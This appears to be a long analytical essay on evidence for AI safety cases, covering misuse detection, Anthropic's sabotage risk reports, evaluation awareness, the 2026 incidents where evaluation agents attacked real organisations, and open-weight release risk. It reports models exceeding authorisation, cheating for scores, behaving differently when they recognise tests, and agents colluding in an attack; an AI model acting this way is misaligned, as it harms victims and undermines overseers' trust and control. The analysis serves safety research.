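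The report also describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform. The lack of public cases before September 2026 was therefore very weak evidence that no such use had occurred.

The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. They had bypassed its regional restrictions, and some had hidden the purpose of their work. Much of the research could have led to medicines as well as weapons.

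Claude's contribution varied widely. In one case, the classifiers confined a researcher to two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In two more cases, the classifiers allowed most of the work by design, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these users were professionals studying new compounds.

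Anthropic took the cases as evidence that people associated with hostile states were doing significant research with possible military uses. It did not take them as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of such states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for trusted users.

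Outsiders can check parts of the cyber cases. Anthropic published technical traces of several attacks, and Microsoft had already described one of the Russian operators' methods in July 2026. The biological cases are much harder to check because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* reports public comment on the threat report but no independent review of its evidence. One X user complained that Anthropic's claims could not be verified, which is largely true of the biological cases. However, naming the scientists might have harmed people whom Anthropic did not accuse of anything. An auditor with confidential access could check the cases without exposing them.

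### Other explanations for silence

A dangerous model may have no observed misuse because few people both want to cause a catastrophe and have the skills to try. In the invented example of 100 attacks per year, the expected number of successes was 0.10 without the model and 0.28 with the safeguarded model. A year without a success therefore has a likelihood ratio of $e^{-0.18}$, or about 0.84, which is weak evidence against the added risk. The number of attackers can also change quickly. If one well-funded group starts a weapons programme, years without misuse by anyone else are little help in predicting what will happen next.

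Harmful projects also take time to complete. If a project needs nine months and the model came out a year ago, only people who started in the first three months could have finished. The evaluator should then set $T$ to a quarter of a year instead of a full year, which raises the bound from 3 to 12 events per year even with perfect detection. A new model has no record when it is released, and the absence of observed misuse of a weaker predecessor is poor evidence about what people could do with the new one.

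Sometimes an attack doesn't happen because safeguards worked. Google wrote that its discovery of one attacker's exploit "may have prevented" a planned wide-scale attack. The absence of an attack for this reason supports an argument that the safeguards are sufficient, but not a claim that the model lacks the capability.

A developer also cannot search conversations it has not kept. One operator in the biological cases ran a platform for dozens of life scientists and used a service with zero data retention to hide their requests. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention. On such a service, $d$ may be close to zero for any project whose requests each look too harmless for live classifiers to block.

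Misuse may also move elsewhere. The same platform sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise warns that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that attackers may use several models at different stages. If one company detects less misuse, its attackers may therefore have switched to a competitor.

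### What a stopped attack supports

When a developer catches an attacker, it learns that someone wanted to misuse the model and that its monitoring can detect at least some such people. This is evidence of both greater risk and better safeguards, so a count of stopped attacks is hard to interpret without knowing the share detected. If a developer stops five attacks in a year and detects 90 per cent of them, there were probably five or six in all. If it detects 10 per cent, there were probably about 50, and most of the attackers went undetected and may still be active.

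How far the attackers had got also matters. Anthropic said that "disrupted", in its conventional-weapons cases, meant it had banned every account it could link to the actor, which shut down the operation. One case involved a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and the ban did not remove what the group had already built.

| Case | What had happened before Anthropic acted | What remained afterwards |
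|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A handful of successful intrusions | Possibly access to victims' networks, which the group appears to have passed to other teams |
| Platform for life scientists, 2026 | Classifiers had blocked the request that led to the investigation | The operator returned within days |
| Weapons group in Yemen | The group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success | A simulation toolkit that works without Claude |

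The blocked request is the best evidence for the safeguards, because Anthropic stopped that piece of work before Claude had helped with it. The other two cases show that monitoring can find serious attackers, but not that it finds them in time. A safety case should report how long passed between an attacker's first harmful request and the ban, and whether the developer's own monitoring or an outside tip exposed the attacker. Even these figures would make monitoring look better than it is, because the attackers who avoid detection longest are the least likely to be counted.

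A stopped attack may not show uplift either. The espionage group got a lot of practical work out of Claude, while the researcher limited to the weak models got mostly clerical help. Both cases still weaken any argument that few capable people would want to misuse a model. The biological cases also show that an argument about novices leaves out people with professional training and laboratory access.

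### "No evidence of misuse"

Developers often report finding no evidence of some kind of misuse. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence of new tactics" in the cyber operations it had disrupted, and no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. By then, Anthropic had detected the espionage campaign but not disclosed it. Both companies could be right, because OpenAI was describing cases on its own platform and said it could not independently verify what attackers did elsewhere. But its statement would have misled anyone who took it as a summary of AI's role in hacking. In early November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations.

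Google's negative findings have also gone out of date quickly. In February 2026, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*, Google had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve breakthroughs that fundamentally changed the threat. On 8 September, it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, but warned that they might be moving towards this.

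Ten weeks later, Google described a system called exploit_agent, which compared software before and after a security fix, identified the flaw and developed an exploit without human involvement. *Google威脅情報報告*, in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, calls it the first such case that Google had seen. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* links the system to activity against French websites. The September statement, "not yet observed", could still have been accurate, because attackers may have begun using the system afterwards, or it may already have been in use without Google's knowledge.

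A topic's absence from a threat report is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has case studies of scams, influence operations and the targeting of individuals. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two propaganda campaigns. Neither includes a biology case, but OpenAI presented these as selected cases, not as the results of a search for every kind of misuse.

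"No evidence" can also mean that nobody was able to look. The classifiers and their logs were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months, during which the company could have said truthfully that the classifiers had flagged nothing there. Because $d$ was zero, the absence of flags had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it was not evidence for or against misuse.

In its risk report, a developer could replace the phrase with a description of the search, including which traffic it examined, over what period, and how many planted examples of misuse the monitor caught. Suppose a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted examples, reads a random half of all traffic for six months and finds no real cases. If each real case would appear in a single conversation, $d$ is about $0.9 \times 0.5$, or 0.45, and the bound is $3/(0.45 \times 0.5)$, or about 13 cases per year. Readers could compare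 this bound with the level of risk the developer considers acceptable. The bound would be too low if real attackers hid their misuse better than the staff who wrote the planted examples.

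## Evidence about how a capable model behaves on its own

Classifiers, account bans and customer vetting guard against people who want to do harm, but offer little protection against harm that nobody asked the model to cause. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a model to run a safety experiment, and the model quietly falsifies the results. The engineer is an authorised user, the request is innocent, and the answer contains nothing that a classifier trained to spot weapons questions is designed to block. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses this risk separately from human misuse, which had been the main concern of Anthropic's policy until then.

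A developer whose model writes most of the company's code can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Instead, the developer has to argue that the model has no harmful goals, that it could not hide such goals from testers if it had them, and that the company would catch it if it acted on them.

### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, makes this argument for Opus 4.6. It asks whether the model's own actions could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and it concentrates on "coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. The argument has four claims:

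1. Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with such goals.
2. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
4. Its abilities to reason in secret and to carry out long, complex plans are too limited for it to do ambitious harm without being caught.

For the first claim, Anthropic cites the record of Opus 4.5, a similar model that had been widely used without warning signs. For the second, it relies on simulated scenarios, early real use and examination of Opus 4.6's internal workings. These showed that the model sometimes misbehaved, for example by sending emails without authorisation and aggressively collecting login tokens. Anthropic attributed this to eagerness to finish assigned tasks and thought it unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe.

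The report then considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaged safety research and hidden flaws in code. It rates the model's lack of harmful inclinations as a strong protection on three routes and a moderate one on the other five. It rates monitoring and related safeguards as moderate on five routes and weak on three. For a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which the model keeps running inside the company outside its control, the report rates the lack of harmful inclinations as moderate and monitoring and related safeguards as weak, and it lists no other substantial protection. It adds that capability limits often help indirectly without appearing in the ratings. On this route, the difficulty of the plan presumably provides much of the protection.

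### The parts that still rest on limited capability

The third and fourth claims are inability claims, and the others depend on them because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model could have fooled the assessors. The same doubt applies to Opus 4.5's clean record.

In SHADE-Arena, one of the tests behind these claims, a model must complete a suspicious side task unnoticed while doing ordinary work. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. If a plan needed three such steps, each with an independent chance of success, it would succeed about 0.6 per cent of the time ($0.18^3$). A model that succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time would complete the plan about 73 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 was already significantly better at this than earlier models, so the protection that low success rates provide could disappear within a few model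 generations.

Anthropic says SHADE-Arena does not provide strong evidence. Another test measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic had no confidence in the result because it had clearly failed to draw out the model's best performance.

Better evidence comes from checking whether the assessment can detect bad behaviour that researchers have planted. In one exercise, an automated audit caught 7 out of 10 behaviours planted in Claude Sonnet 3.5. If the audit never raised false alarms, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, which is useful but far from decisive. One of the three it missed was holding back effort on research, which could pass for ordinary weakness. The models tested were also older and weaker, and a more capable one would probably be harder to catch.

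### METR's verdict

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It also agrees with the second and fourth claims and mostly agrees with the first. It is "uncertain" about the third, that the model could not hide harmful goals. This uncertainty is consistent with accepting the second claim, which is only that Anthropic searched for such goals and found none.

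METR objected mainly that Anthropic had not analysed in depth how much the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, and that it had little convincing evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. The main evidence for that limit was the survey of 16 staff. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act unnoticed, but slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not used the model for weeks without a major incident.

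### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. This makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety, because a model with harmful goals might behave well only when it thinks evaluators are watching.

Suppose such a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests, while a harmless model never misbehaves. The likelihood ratio of 100 clean tests then depends on how many the harmful model recognises:

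| Tests recognised, out of 100 | Likelihood ratio of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 |
| 50 | 0.005 |
| 95 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1 |

More tests help if the model mistakes some of them for real use. With 1,000 tests, of which the model recognises 95 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.005. If the model recognises every test, the tests provide no evidence, however many there are.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was in a test about as much as Opus 4.5 did. This reasoning moderately affected its behaviour, mainly whether it went along with harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, so counting explicit mentions gives only a lower bound on how often the model considers whether it is being tested.

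To reduce the problem, Anthropic suppressed internal activity linked to the model suspecting it was being tested, and ran most of its important tests with and without this change. It also copied the tools and prompts its staff use, and studied the model's behaviour in real work. Anthropic considered the risk adequately managed for Opus 4.6 but expected it to remain a significant challenge.

An experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, described by thezvi, shows how a test can hide the trait it is meant to detect. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including cheating. The model cheated significantly less when they presented impossible coding problems as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that it was expected to show restraint. Before this training, the same label made no significant difference to the model's behavior.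 Real evaluations are rarely labeled so plainly, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in ordinary testing.

### Eight claims for newer models

The August report covers more capable models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It divides misalignment into "pervasive" kinds, which appear in many situations, and "context-dependent" kinds, which appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Its eight claims are these:

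1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this.
5. Anthropic is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment or from the unknown context-dependent kind.
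6. It is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight routes to catastrophe cover the threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

The report breaks down each kind of risk as

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{misalignment}) \times \text{expected harm} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}$$

According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail without the first, the inability claim. A model that could act covertly could pass the tests and evade the monitors, so two factors in the formula would be too low at once.

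Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic puts the probability of misalignment at 1 per cent and the share of harm not prevented at 10 per cent, which gives a product of 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that if the first claim is false, the true figures are 10 and 90 per cent, which gives 9 per cent. A 5 per cent chance that the first claim is false then raises the average from 0.1 to about 0.55 per cent, and more than four fifths of that comes from the case where the claim is false. Better evidence about covert capabilities would do more about this part of the risk than extra monitoring of the ordinary kind, which does little.

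thezvi thinks the first claim is probably true for now but rejects the sixth, because a company that has failed to notice pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have prevented the harm from it. That objection seems right, although measures such as restricting a model's access to sensitive systems can limit harm that nobody has noticed.

The fifth claim depends heavily on monitoring. Anthropic's system leaves some traffic unread and passes alarms through a second filter that reduces false alarms about 185-fold. In two cases, this filter also discarded most of the true alarms. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records per week. A model that misbehaves repeatedly will probably still be caught if the filter discards true alarms at random, but the same behaviour could escape every time if the discarded alarms follow a pattern.

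### From "very low" to "low"

In June 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". The summary of the system card had said "low" until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June. In August, the company raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic has a separate rating for biological weapons, which it revised after finding that its filters had been off.

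Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain of them. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 repeats the "low" rating and the reason for it. thezvi would have chosen "medium", but points out that the ratings have no strict definitions. Readers can therefore tell that Anthropic became more worried, but not by how much.

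### The incidents of summer 2026

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents from an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

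On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests, according to Rep. Casar's office.

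Three breaches in 141,006 test runs is about one in 47,000, but the rate would be higher if only some of those runs had internet access. thezvi believes they all did, while Rep. Casar's office describes them only as the runs Anthropic reviewed. The office has also asked whether Anthropic can confirm there were no other incidents.

### Whether the incidents refute the arguments

None of these incidents establishes that a model had a hidden, lasting goal of its own, and none caused a catastrophe. They all occurred in tests of hacking ability, and METR's account of the OpenAI agents is consistent with a model pursuing a test result too far. The incidents therefore don't refute Anthropic's central claims about coherent harmful goals, though they seem to make those claims less certain.

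Its treatment of overeagerness is weaker. The February report said that Opus 4.6 took unauthorised steps to finish tasks, but considered such behaviour unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. By the summer, similar behaviour in newer models appeared to have led to attacks on real organisations. A model can do serious damage without a secret plan if it disregards limits while pursuing an assigned goal. thezvi makes a related criticism of the August report, which he says concentrates on intentional harm and neglects harm incidental to some other aim.

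The incidents are also evidence against the claim that developers would catch a misbehaving model. In its February report, Anthropic reasoned that if dangerous information spread to hundreds of copies of a model over a few days, someone would probably notice in time to stop it. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents took part in an attack for three days, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to the agents. This doesn't directly refute Anthropic's claim, because OpenAI is a different company with different monitors. But Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its own incidents.

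The tests were misconfigured or ran without the usual safeguards. This matters for arguments about misuse, because a filter that was turned off can't be said to have failed to stop an attack. These conditions are a weaker defence of claims about what a model does unprompted, because those claims depend partly on keeping the model inside its test. A misconfigured test also shows what a model does with an opportunity that its developer never meant to give it.

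A model that believes everything around it is simulated may attack a real target by mistake. Evaluation awareness would then make the model look worse than it is, instead of better. Rep. Casar's office has asked Anthropic for the task prompts and for what the models' reasoning shows, which could help distinguish a mistake from disregard for limits. A mistaken attack still harms its victim, but it would need a different remedy.

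It is hard to decide what the incidents refute, partly because Anthropic had not said in advance what would count against its claims. METR had complained that the report on Opus 4.6 never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would contradict the claim that the model had no dangerous goals. A developer could set such limits before testing, for example by stating how many unauthorised actions in 100,000 opportunities would make it withdraw the claim.

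## Justifying the release of open-weight models

After AI agents attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could read the logs and change how they ran the models. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both options, because anyone can copy the model and run it on a private computer. Once the weights are public, most of the arguments that have replaced the claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities no longer work.

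Classifiers, monitoring and account bans protect only a service that the developer controls. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can deliberately train it away. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that further training on harmless data can also wear down a model's safety training. (They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.) Evidence that a model behaved well before release may therefore not apply to the versions people use afterward.

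*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies, which users can pass on to others. Because the developer sees almost none of the traffic, its chance of detecting misuse, $d$, is close to zero, so the upper bound on the rate of misuse after a period with no detected misuse, $3/(dT)$, is too high to be reassuring.

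The developer can still argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability even after an attacker has modified it. The developer can try to make that true by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Or it can concede that the model has the capability and argue that the release adds little to what people can already do.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. Testing only the released version would have revealed little, because it refused to answer one set of biological-threat questions and so scored zero. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore simulated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.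 They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, and then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI has not released these versions.

The model almost entirely stopped refusing and kept its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues then compared the modified versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both domains. In biology, they also compared them with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

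| Tests | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four | One point better on one test, worse on three | Best overall, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four from the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete an attack in the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level capture-the-flag exercise to solve three quarters of the exercises. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

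OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either domain. This is an inability argument with stronger elicitation. It addresses whether a capable attacker could train the model to help with an attack, rather than whether the released model will help. The result is persuasive about most attackers, because few of them have training tools as good as OpenAI's.

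This argument also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. If o3 was closer to the High threshold than the company thought, so was the modified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues add that their training sets were small and the software around the model was simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of it. Better software can greatly improve a model's performance, as Naptime's scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo. If this makes a closed model more capable, the developer can add safeguards, but the claim that an open-weight model lacks dangerous capabilities has to stay true through every improvement people make for as long as copies exist.

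The argument also works only for models that are still weak enough. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar rate, even small open models could reach High, and that developers would then need new approaches.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

One such approach is to remove dangerous material before training, so that an attacker has less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A keyword search flagged documents about potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed everything flagged, between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the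 computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models could not compare the possible answers, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the missing biology. Protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It failed quickly even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

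The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a longer one would cost little more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the harmless stand-in data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

The filtered models also did well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage needs the model less. That is fair for simple facts, but less so if the user needs the model to explain the passage or combine it with others.

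OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved several kinds of biology data in training, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two results are compatible if a model can learn a subject from half the usual material but not from almost none. Larger models may also be better at learning from what a filter misses, and O'Brien and colleagues call for tests at larger scales.

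By November 2026, Tse and colleagues had further studies to support filtering training data, and called it one of the most durable defences available. They also say researchers have not established which training texts produce which capabilities. This is a particular problem for hacking, which depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai greatly improved its model's hacking scores by extending the later stages of training, without changing the underlying model. To prevent this, a filter on the original training data would have had to remove whatever those later stages built on, which was probably a lot of normal code.

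If filtering does work at scale, it could support an inability argument, because a model that still fails after many different attempts to elicit a capability probably doesn't have it. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work for this reasoning, but acknowledge that their own attacks, like other attempts to elicit capabilities, give only a lower bound on what the model could do.

### What one release adds

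A developer can also argue that a release carries little marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the increase.
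6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They used these steps to judge seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, they found that open models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt a model to depict a particular person and had already done so. They considered the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools.

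The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved. They also said that an incomplete study does not show an increased risk. That is the right standard for a researcher who claims that open models are dangerous. But a developer making a safety case must show that its release adds little risk, and cannot treat a lack of studies as evidence of this.

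The answer also depends on what the developer compares its model with. In the earlier invented example, 100 attackers a year achieved 0.28 successes with safeguards and 1.00 without them. Suppose a company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Attackers can now avoid the safeguards by using that model, so the release adds 0.72 successes a year. If a second company publishes a similar model a month later, it can truthfully say that its release adds no successes.

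An open release therefore adds the most risk when the safeguards on closed models work well. In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what attackers could get through jailbreaks. This is a sensible way to compare capabilities, but using it to measure marginal risk would treat o3's safeguards as ineffective. OpenAI's comparison with other open models avoids this problem, but it probably overstates what gpt-oss added because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training.

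### The moving baseline

Even if every developer correctly measures the marginal risk of its release, the total risk can keep growing. Suppose each release adds 10 per cent to the risk that exists when it comes out. After eight releases, the risk is $1.1^8$, or about 2.14, times its starting level.

Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that open models do not reach High or Critical through a series of small steps without anyone objecting. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the accumulated change calls for a different release threshold. A developer could also keep the baseline fixed, for example at the risk before the first of the eight releases, or compare its model only with models already judged safe, as an EU rule does in some cases.

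The main reply is that defences improve too. If better defences cut the risk by about 9 per cent between one release and the next, the risk is the same after all eight releases as it was at the start. Open models may help improve defences. A small hospital that cannot join a programme like Glasswing could run an open model on its own machines to look for flaws, without sending sensitive data to an AI company. Outside researchers can inspect the weights, which some safety research requires. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models let people outside a few companies help decide what AI may do.

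Tse and colleagues build this reply into their thresholds. In their framework, a release is unacceptable when the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the conditions of use together create more risk than society can absorb. Releasing the same model might become acceptable once DNA suppliers screen their orders or software companies patch faster. This makes sense, but it also requires developers to estimate how much risk society can absorb, which is hard to measure and easy to overestimate. Tse and colleagues concede that openness lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

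The benefits of openness can justify accepting a risk, but they are not evidence that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits against the risk. A developer that relies on the benefits to justify a release should therefore say how much additional risk it is accepting.

### Independent tests of the 2026 models

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested several of the leading open-weight models of 2026. Their results matter more when the developer publishes little. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai reported no results on cyber capability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was probably the most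 capable open-weight model at the time and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits for known flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can remove its refusals altogether.

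CAISI did not measure how accurate the biology answers were, but it found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, five months after it started treating a model as High in biology. General ability is not the same as skill in biology, but a developer would need test results to support an inability argument for a model this capable.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released 5 months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was just under 7 months behind, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of a model released 7 months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. CAISI estimated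 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind in general capabilities.

AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The actual window may be a little shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. It may also lengthen again, since the tests do not show how soon open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

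Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before that deadline, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

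One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from well under 1 per cent to about 44 per cent. But it is enough to refute a claim that the model cannot carry out such an attack, especially as an attacker can keep trying. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems. On another test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the leading models did so in an average of 20 tasks. An inability argument might therefore still hold for harder targets.

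Moonshot AI published the weights anyway, as Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*. An assessment four days before a planned release leaves the developer little time to act on it, and leaves evaluators little time to find out what the model could do after the kind of training OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Neither body reported attempting such training on Kimi K3.

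### GLM-5.3 and a delay of two weeks

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It launched the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It published the weights on 28 August, after what it described as further safety evaluation and hardening. The model card has a section headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", so Z.ai was now reporting the kind of result it had left out for GLM-5.2.

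Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and its predecessor at 24.4 per cent. CAISI had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, and one benchmark is limited evidence of whether a model can carry out a whole attack. If the comparison holds, anyone could download a model with almost the same score less than five months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview.

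Two weeks of hardening could do little about that, because attackers can remove any refusals Z.ai added. The delay was more useful for warning defenders. Z.ai said it had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. At the launch, only 53 of the flaws were public, and the company was still notifying projects about most of the others. People with the weights might rediscover any flaws that those projects had not yet patched.

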